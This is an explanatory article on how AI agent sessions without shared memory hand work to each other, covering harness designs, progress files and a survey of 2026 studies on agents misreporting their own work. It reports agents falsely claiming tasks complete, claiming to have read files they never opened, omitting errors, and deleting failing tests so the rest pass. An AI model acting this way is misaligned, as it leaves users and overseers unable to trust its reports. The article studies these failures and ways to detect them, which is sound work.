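# Verifiable handoffs between AI agent sessions that share no memory

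## How one session hands its work to the next

A verifiable handoff is a set of files, notes and logs that one session of an AI agent leaves in a form the next session can check. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and call other programs. Developers now give agents jobs that take hours or days, such as building a web application or moving a company's data from one database to another. Many of these jobs are too long for a single session, so they are split across a series of sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the earlier ones and has only the records they left.

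This arrangement works badly when the written record is wrong. If an agent ends a run by noting that all the tests pass when they don't, the agent in the next run may build on broken code. Engineers can guard against this with several kinds of record. Provenance records link a statement or file to the sources and steps behind it, tool traces list an agent's commands and their results so that somebody can rerun them, and signed logs make later tampering visible. The usefulness of each depends on what an agent loses between runs and what the software around it keeps.

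### Why nothing carries over

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and running the model does not change them. An instance, or running copy of the model, can therefore draw only on what training built into the weights and the text it receives as input. It has no access to an earlier session's work unless that work is in one of them.

This is true even within a single conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers an interface that is stateless by default. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, every request must contain the full conversation history. A chat appears to have memory because a program resends the transcript each time. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests, but the thread expires five minutes after its last request. The feature saves the developer from resending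 the same text but does not change the model.

The harness is the program that does the resending. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the software scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails. In Anthropic's description of the loop, the harness sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns text, a request for a tool call ("run this command"), or both. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the transcript and sends everything back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The model never accesses the disk itself; it outputs requests for file operations, and the harness carries them out. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an empty context to its end.

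A session can end because a process crashes, somebody closes a laptop, or the context window fills up. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's newest models have windows of a million tokens, while some of its older ones have 200,000. The developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, every message, every tool result and the model's own reasoning all count toward the total, so an agent that reads source files and test output all day uses many tokens. A bigger window delays the problem, but accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. In *Long-running Agents*, an overview of the designs then in use, Osmani (2026) judged that no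 planned context window would hold a 24-hour run.

A harness can continue working in two ways when the context window is nearly full. One is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary, and developers can supply their own summarizing instructions in case the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. The other is a context reset, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context and a structured handoff from the old one. "Handoff" here means everything that one session leaves for the next, including files, notes, logs and test results. The session that leaves the work is the predecessor, and the session that takes it up is the successor.

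Whether a developer needs compaction or resets depends partly on the model. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so resets became essential. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran a whole build in one session, with compaction along the way. Better models may therefore need fewer separate sessions, but after compaction they still work from a summary shorter than what it replaced, and the summary alone does not show what was left out.

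### What the harness keeps

Because the model stores nothing, the harness and its storage must hold all records that survive a session, and it matters who wrote them.

The model writes some of the handoff itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, edit and delete files in a directory, and the developer's application stores them. When the tool is on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction for Claude to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. According to Anthropic, each new session of Claude Code, its coding agent, loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever comes first.

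The harness itself writes other records. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness writes each event to an append-only log, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be edited. (Anthropic calls this log "the session", which is a different use of the word.) The log is stored outside both the harness and the machine that runs the agent's code. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The harness can also use the log to recover messages that compaction removes from the context window, which would be lost if nothing had stored them. For example, it can fetch the few events that led up to a particular action.

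A test run can leave a record in both the log and the progress note. The log contains the command the harness executed and its output, while the note contains whatever the model wrote about the run. The next session normally starts from the note, since the full log of a long job can be larger than the context window. But the model can report a failing test as passing when it writes the note.

### Anthropic's 2025 harness

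Most later accounts refer to the design in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025. The post compares a long agent job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had run Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows, on requests as short as "build a clone of claude.ai", and compaction alone was not enough to produce a production-quality application.

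The agent failed in two main ways. First, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through. The next session found a half-finished, undocumented feature, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Second, later in a project, an instance would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done too early. The post also covers a third failure, which ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a third-party case study of the design, describes in some detail. Claude would change the code, perhaps run unit tests (which exercise small pieces of a program separately) or send a request to the server, and then mark the feature complete even though it did not work for someone using the application.

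Anthropic's remedy starts with a special first session, the initializer. It runs the same model in the same harness as every later session, and only its prompt is different. It leaves four things behind:

- a script, init.sh, that starts the application;
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, in which each session logs what it did;
- a first commit in git, the version-control program that keeps successive snapshots of a project, each with a message explaining the change;
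- a feature list that expands the user's short request into specific requirements.

The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing the feature and a "passes" field, which the initializer sets to false. The "New Chat" button, for example, has five steps: go to the main interface, click the button, verify that a new conversation appears, check that the chat area shows its welcome state, and look for the conversation in the sidebar. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, over ordinary formatted text because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries improperly. The prompt also forbids removing or editing tests. Osmani says this is because agents deleting failing tests to make the rest pass is a very common failure.

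Every later session follows the same routine. The agent confirms which directory it is in, reads the git history and the progress file, and picks the most important feature that does not yet pass. Before changing anything, it runs init.sh and tests the basic functions, which in the clone meant starting a chat, sending a message and checking that a reply came back. It then works on the one feature it picked. At the end it commits the code with a descriptive message, updates the progress file, and leaves the project in what Anthropic calls a clean state, with no major bugs and nothing the next developer must tidy up first. If a change goes wrong, the agent can use git to return to a version that worked. According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a PyPI package that follows the same two-part pattern, a later session takes 5 to 15 minutes, and building all 200 features typically takes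 many hours.

Anthropic addressed the third failure by giving Claude a tool for controlling a web browser and telling it to test each feature as a human user would, with clicks and screenshots. According to ZenML, this helped a great deal, and Claude found bugs that were not apparent from the code. However, the tool could not show Claude the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them stayed buggier than the rest.

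The post makes it hard to judge how well the whole design works because, as ZenML points out, Anthropic published no completion rates, bug counts or comparison with a simpler baseline. There is also no figure for how often a feature marked as passing was broken. Anthropic tuned the design for web applications and left open whether it carries over to fields such as scientific research. Anthropic conceded in a 2026 post that applications from the earlier harnesses often looked impressive but still had real bugs when somebody tried to use them, and that agents tend to praise their own work. The later design uses a separate evaluator to judge the work. The pattern has lasted, though. Anthropic's current documentation for the memory tool recommends the same initializer session, progress log and feature checklist, and Osmani found that systems from Cursor and Google also keep state in outside files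 or logs.

The harness lets a successor find out quickly where the work stands, but some parts of the handoff are easier to verify than others. The git history contains the code itself, which the successor can read and run. A feature entry contains test steps as well as a verdict, so a successor that doubts the verdict can repeat the five steps. However, the coding agent sets "passes: true" itself, and nothing in the entry shows that anyone followed the steps the first time. The progress file is prose, and a statement in it can read the same whether the agent tested the work thoroughly or not at all.

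### Handoffs to trust and handoffs to check

A claim is a statement in a handoff that a successor could check. To check it, the successor needs evidence it can access, other than the predecessor's word, that would look different if the statement were false. Without such evidence, the successor can only trust the statement or discard it.

Some handoffs have to be trusted whole because the developer can't read them. When OpenAI's interface compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning into the next run. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer can pass it on but cannot open it and compare its statements with the test output. It may still be a good way to continue a conversation.

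A readable note is better, though how much better varies from line to line. Take an invented example. An agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database table to a new one, a job that programmers call a migration, and one session ends by leaving this note for its successor:

> (a) All 212 tests pass.
> (b) The fix for the duplicate orders is live on the staging server.
> (c) The payment vendor allows 100 requests a second, so keep batches small.
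> (d) Maria Lindqvist, head of operations, approved deleting the old table.

The four lines look alike, and the predecessor may have been equally confident of all of them. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

The successor can settle claim (a) by re-running the test suite on the code it inherited and counting the results. This is the easiest of the four claims to check because it takes little effort and needs nobody's cooperation. The total number of tests also matters. If the suite had 215 tests the day before and the predecessor deleted three that failed, all 212 remaining tests would pass, and the deletion would show only in the git history.

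Tests on the agent's own machine can't verify claim (b), because it concerns a different computer. The fix can be correct, tested and committed without having reached the staging server, which is a rehearsal copy of the live system. The successor needs an outside record, such as the deployment system's list of which version went to which server and when. That list is independent if neither the agent nor its harness controls what goes into it. The successor could also query the server for the version it is running. In either case, it should get a current answer, since a colleague may have put another version on the server after the claim was made.

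Claim (c) may have come from the vendor's documentation, a contract or an old forum post, but the note doesn't cite a source. The original source would settle the number. Testing is a poor substitute, because a burst of 150 requests might get through on a quiet afternoon and still break the vendor's terms. The second half of the line gives advice about batches that doesn't obviously follow from the limit. Sending 10,000 orders one at a time takes 10,000 requests, while sending them a hundred at a time takes 100, so a limit on requests would seem to favor large batches. The predecessor may have meant bursts of simultaneous requests, or had some other reason that it didn't write down. Confirming the limit on the vendor's page would therefore still not tell the successor what to do about the batches.

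Claim (d) requires proof of authority. The successor cannot check it by re-running anything, and the agent's own logs can show at most that the agent read some text containing the approval. The successor needs evidence that the approval came from Lindqvist, such as an entry in the company's ticket system under Lindqvist's own account. It also needs to know that the approval covers this table and that a head of operations is entitled to give it. Asking Lindqvist again would take a minute, whereas a mistake here could do the most harm of the four claims because deleting a table may be impossible to undo.

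With little extra effort, the earlier session could have made its note easier to check by including the test command and the commit it ran on, the deployment number, the address of the vendor's page, and a link to the ticket. These details would show the next session where to check each claim, though they wouldn't make any claim true.

### Five properties of a record

People who call a record like the migration note "verified" may mean any of several different things. The note is authentic if it comes from the session it names as its author. It is unaltered (or has integrity) if its text is still what that session wrote. It is complete if it omits nothing that happened, such as an earlier test run with nine failures. It is reproducible if repeating the recorded steps gives the same result, 212 passes. It is true if its claims are correct, meaning that the fix is running on the staging server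 and the approval was given.

A record can have only some of these properties. If the predecessor misread a deployment message, its note about the staging server is false, even though it is authentic and unaltered. If a test suite checks the wrong thing, its 212 passes are reproducible but may be irrelevant to the duplicate orders.

Developers who use Anthropic's API can write Claude's earlier replies in a conversation themselves, so a transcript in which Claude appears to report 212 passing tests could contain a sentence that Claude never generated. The blocks that hold the model's reasoning are better protected because they carry cryptographic signatures, which Anthropic's servers use to verify that the blocks are authentic. A valid signature is good evidence of where the reasoning came from, but the reasoning may still rest on a test result that the model misread.

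## How often agents misreport their own work

In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports with records of their work to measure how often the agents misreported it. The rates ranged from 3% to about 80%, largely because the groups counted different things in different settings.

### What counts as an unfaithful report

A report is unfaithful if it contains a claim about the agent's own work that the agent's records contradict or do not support. This definition follows *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), by Yang, He and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft. In one of their cases, an agent reported that a project's pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing in its records showed 10. In another, an agent assured the user that a rebuilt plugin should start normally, but its records did not support this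 because it had tested the plugin only with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin hung when the user tried it.

An unsupported claim is unfaithful even if it turns out to be true, because the agent had no basis for it. But the researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it.

Faithful reporting is separate from good work, since an agent can accurately describe a task it left unfinished or misreport one it did well. An inaccurate report is also not necessarily dishonest. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which proposes checking agents' final reports against re-graded results, calls a claim of success on a run that provably failed a "lie", but cautions that the check shows only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it was.

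Agents can mislead by omission too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that report success in their summaries and leave out errors or timeouts in the tool output. It also describes agents that recognize they can't verify something and then report it as confirmed.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues took their material from a dataset of sessions between developers and coding agents working on the developers' own projects. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (*SWE-chat*, 2026) collected the dataset from public repositories whose owners had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions and links them to the resulting commits.

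The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were not about work or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second author verified the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

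The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they could not settle from the surviving records. But the 37% counts a miscounted list the same as a false statement about a live server. The researchers present it as describing their sample, not as an estimate for the whole dataset.

The sample is also narrow. Baumann and colleagues describe the developers as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Sessions whose output someone threw away may have left no log. Nobody has yet repeated the measurement inside a company with private code and a formal release process.

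A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes. This figure covers only problems that developers noticed, so it can't be compared directly with a share of all reports.

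Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of trouble per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of what remained. The growth in share was statistically significant in the combined data, but not in editor-based or command-line sessions separately. Because the overall rate fell, the larger share does not show that misreporting became more common.

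### Real evidence for the wrong claim

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues assembled a second collection. They started from 1,221 misreporting annotations by Tang and colleagues and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims, which fell into four categories:

- **Overstated task success** (235 claims, 69.3%). One agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 results.
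- **Misreported observations** (45 claims, 13.3%). The miscounted to-do items belong here.
- **Faulty technical explanations** (42 claims, 12.4%). One agent explained some missing output by claiming that a tool never prints its completion message in a dry run, and the user produced a dry run that contained the message.
- **Misattributed evidence** (28 claims, 8.3%). One agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

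The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories. The collection overrepresents errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A button that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong theory about why it broke, so overstated success may account for a smaller share of misreports in general than it does here.

In 110 of the claims in that largest category, agents said something was complete when an identifiable part was missing. In another 71, they promised behavior under a condition the code did not handle. In the remaining 56, they treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result, as with the plugin and its mock client.

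Many of these agents had done real work and had real evidence. In one case, an agent asked to update a contributor's pull request merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed its work and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first pushed to the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It eventually realized it had the wrong repository, pushed the merge commit to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to that commit.

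In another case, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

Repeating the agents' own checks might not have helped, because the 225 tests would have passed again and the old version of the service could have passed another health check. A reviewer could have caught the first error by comparing the commit at the head of the pull request with the one the agent had pushed, and the second by comparing the commit running in production with the one that contained the fix. The staging-server claim in the migration note needs the same kind of comparison.

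After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The agent that miscounted the to-do items had to correct the number both in the conversation and in a project file called STATE.md. If nobody had questioned the count, a later session could have read the wrong total in that file with no obvious reason to doubt it.

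### Checking reports against the trace

The researchers then tested whether software could find unfaithful claims without waiting for a user to object. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Given a complete report and the trace of tool calls that preceded it, the tool picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the supporting evidence. The four categories guide what it looks for. It receives nothing produced after the report, so it works from the same material as a successor that inherits the report and the trace.

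For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published rates imply that 484 of those claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
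| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Plain request | 289 | 195 | 78 | 59.71% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector had higher recall (the share of unfaithful claims that a method flagged) and higher precision (the share of its flags that were correct) than the plain request. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request found no clear problem.

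FaithDetector still missed 13% of the unfaithful claims. About one in thirty of the claims it did not flag was unfaithful, compared with one in ten for the plain request. These figures exclude claims that the annotators could not settle from the records. A successor will also encounter such claims, and a tool that reads only the trace is unlikely to settle them.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that `npm install` had generated the file `package-lock.json`. The trace showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, and the command normally creates this file. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterward that the file existed.

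The comparison tests two whole procedures, so it can't show whether the categories helped or whether most of the gain came from making the model go through the report claim by claim. The authors acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend using the detector to help a human reviewer, not to replace one.

Language models have done much worse at a related task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could spot false success, meaning an agent's claim to have finished a task when the final state of its environment showed otherwise. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation) on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The same models reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. The judges relied on confident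 closing language in tau2-bench and on the number of actions in AppWorld. The studies used different models and tasks, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about method. Still, it makes sense to ask a reviewing model which record supports each claim rather than whether the run looks successful.

### Agents that claim to have read everything

In benchmarks that check outcomes with software, the rate at which agents falsely report success varies widely by setting. Advani found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs in the tau2-bench domains where only the agent could act. In a telecom domain where the simulated user could act too, the rate was 3%. Among AppWorld coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work, it was 75.8%.

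In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims to have read the files they were asked to review. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, dates from September 2026 and has five scenarios. An agent must audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments program is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, or turn a software team's backlog into a plan. Each scenario has between 100 and 519 files, which fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested, so lack of space does not explain why those models skipped files.

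The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Software then searched the trace for text from each file. It used a generous standard, counting a file as touched if the trace contained even one line that appeared in no other file.

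Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files for each of these incomplete reviews. It found that the agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

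| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
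| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are harder to spot than false claims. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported its work honestly, stating that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread ones.

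The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they could have reported, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Splitting the work among several agents reduced misleading reports, but only because it left fewer reviews incomplete. In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that do part of the job and report back to the main one. With subagents required, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31%.

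The headline rate is not a reliable estimate for agent work in general. The authors built large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The judge's verdicts look stable. It assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of those runs. The authors suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this.

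### Reports that admit unfinished work

In a third study, *AgentSWE* (October 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues gave coding agents the harder job of building or improving other agents. The benchmark has 25 tasks. Ten require a new agent from a written description, ten require new features in an existing one, and five require a higher score on some measurable goal. The main comparison used five models in OpenAI's Codex harness: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The new agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases that their builders had not seen.

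Wang and colleagues audited the final reports from the creation and optimization tasks, comparing each with the builder's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. Of 61 final reports, 9 (about 15%) made completion claims that these records contradicted. This is lower than the 37% in the SWE-chat sample, but the test was narrower because it excluded claims that merely lacked support. The researchers also did not count a report about development tests as contradicted just because the delivered agent later failed on unseen cases.

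Of the 61 reports, 40 asserted completion and 21 admitted partial work or failure. All nine contradicted reports were in the first group. If the nine had been scattered at random, they would all have landed there less than 2% of the time, so the pattern is probably not luck. Part of the reason may be that an agent that admits it did not finish makes fewer claims of completion that could be contradicted. The second group is also small enough that, even with a true error rate of 13%, it would contain no errors about one time in twenty. A successor with limited time could reasonably start by checking the reports that claim full success, but it can't assume that every detail in the others is right.

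Several of the contradicted reports described the wrong version of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described features from its fourth round of development, but the benchmark had selected the third-round version for delivery, and that version lacked them. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation resolving. The previous round's feedback had scored both development cases 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

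In the tasks that added features to existing agents, 33 runs delivered an agent that could be tested, and 13 of those agents also reported outcomes that their own logs or stored state contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied the change locally.

### Five reports in a row

Even a moderate error rate adds up when a long job passes through many sessions. Suppose five sessions each write one report, and each report independently has a 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim. The chance that all five reports are free of unfaithful claims is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one contains an unfaithful claim is about 90%.

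Real sessions are unlikely to be independent. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 51.9% chance of visible misalignment if the previous session in the same repository had some, compared with 33.6% if it had none. Their measure covers every kind of trouble that developers objected to, but misreporting was among the kinds that tended to recur from one session to the next. This could be because the model, the harness and the difficulty of the project often stay the same between sessions.

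Clustering lowers the 90% figure because unfaithful reports are concentrated in some projects, leaving others with none. If one unfaithful report raised the chance of another in the same proportion as in Tang's data, while the average stayed at 37%, about 86% of five-report series would contain at least one unfaithful report. In the extreme case, where each project's reports were either all faithful or all unfaithful, the figure would be 37%, but all five reports in every affected project would be unfaithful.

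The calculation counts false claims when agents write them, even if they are corrected later. The next session may discover an error by running the application and correct the record, or it may trust the report and copy the error into its own. Agents may also make mistakes at a different rate in notes meant for another session, since those in the SWE-chat sample were writing mainly for developers, who could object immediately.

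## What handoff notes preserve and what they lose

A handoff note is much shorter than the work it describes, so it can be accurate and still omit something the next session needs. A harness designer must decide how much of the previous session's record to pass on. The next session could receive only the files as they stand, or the whole trace, with every command and its output. Notes fall between these extremes, and a model can write them as free prose or fit them into a form with fixed fields.

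### Four handoffs of the same unfinished work

KC and Budathoki (2026) compared these four options in *Handoff Debt*, using 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real code repository and pass hidden tests. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started each task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after its first edit following a failed check. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached that last stage, for a total of 181 interruption points.

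At each point the researchers froze the files and gave every successor the same copy, along with the original task. What else it received depended on the form of handoff:

- **Files only:** nothing more.
- **Raw trace:** the log of the predecessor's actions and their results up to the interruption.
- **Free summary:** prose notes that a model wrote from that log.
- **Structured note:** a form with fixed fields, which software and a model filled in between them.

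The successors ran on Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral, and made 2,172 takeovers in all. The table shows how many tasks they solved and the median number of events per takeover, where an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Handoff | Qwen solved | Qwen events | Gemma solved | Gemma events | Devstral solved | Devstral events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
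| Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Any account of the earlier work shortened the successor's job. The median number of events fell by 20 to 59%, and the total text the models processed fell by 42 to 63%. This was true even of the trace, because its long first prompt saved many later turns.

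The effect on success was weaker. The trace raised the solved rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes raised it by 1 to 10 points, and the gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. KC and Budathoki did not adjust for testing nine comparisons, and the trace results for Qwen (p = 0.035) and Gemma (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after a strict adjustment.

The solved rates also combine two jobs, preserving finished work and completing unfinished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the hidden tests, so the successor only had to leave it working. Devstral solved a net 17 more tasks with a free summary than with files alone, and 13 of that 17 came from not breaking finished work. At the 110 points where the work was simply incomplete, successors with only the files finished 14–24% of tasks. Each model's best form of handoff raised this to 24–28%,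 though Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none.

Success rates can fail to reflect the extra effort. Shuyu Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, gave agents a planning task with a 24-turn limit and dropped the older part of their history. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, a difference well within chance, but its calls to look up information tripled, from 21 to 64. The same cut caused no surge in ALFWorld, a second environment where an agent can observe the relevant state again directly.

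*Handoff Debt* did not measure whether successors catch false notes. The researchers planted no errors and did not count how often successors checked or corrected claims, though the prompt told every successor to treat the handoff as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth" and to verify important claims. The drop in events is therefore ambiguous, because a successor that accepts a note unchecked also takes fewer steps than one that repeats the tests. KC and Budathoki read runs by hand and found that some successors relied too heavily on the predecessor's interpretation and continued an unproductive approach.

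### What goes into a structured note

The structured note in *Handoff Debt* separates what software can copy from the logs from what a model has to put into words.

| Software fills in | A model writes |
|---|---|
| Whether the repository has changed | Its understanding of the problem |
| Source files changed | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Latest test or build command | Failures and error messages observed |
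| Evidence from that command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Outcome of checks since the last source edit | What may need undoing |
| Whether the work still needs completion | Recommended next action |

In a shortened example, the software's half lists one changed file, the command `pytest path/to/test.py -q` and a failed assertion. The model's half explains that the predecessor changed how the program normalizes a value, that this might affect existing behavior, and that the successor should start with the failing assertion.

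Under this division, a model can't misreport a test result that software copies straight from the log, although the test may still be the wrong one. In the migration note, the 212 passing tests would belong in the left column. But the payment vendor's limit and Lindqvist's approval would remain in the model's words, and the form doesn't require the model to cite a source for either.

A structured note can also leave out something important. On one task from the testing tool pytest, successors with the raw trace or the free summary solved the problem, but the successor with the structured note failed because the note's form left it unclear whether the last check had passed. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the predecessor's fix. On another Sphinx task,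 only the successor with the raw trace succeeded.

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for structured notes. They wrote 739 tasks in which a model takes over a conversation, a series of tool calls or a coding report partway through. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks when it inherited an organized list of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The rate was 42.8% with a prose summary limited to the same length and 44.7% with the most recent part of the transcript.

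Part of that gap came from the setup, which cut some summaries short and gave the structured version extra information about the coding reports. On 429 tasks without either problem, structured summaries still scored 3 points out of 100 higher than prose ones. Their lead over a recent transcript was less reliable. When the researchers also required the reported order status to match the tool's output, five of the six models tested did worse with structured summaries than with the transcript, though only one of those differences was statistically clear.

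Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks. It reached 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out what was still true from the record. In 2 of 114 runs, the model taking over changed a customer's address again even though its handoff listed the change as complete.

### A chain of eight agents

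Both of those experiments involved only one handoff. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) tested a chain of eight agents that had to discover for themselves what was worth passing on.

Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. An agent reads a screen, types a few actions and sees what changes. Each "life" is scored from 0 to 5 and ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a fatal rule or reaches the goal. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the screen doesn't explain how they work. The states of two lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first.

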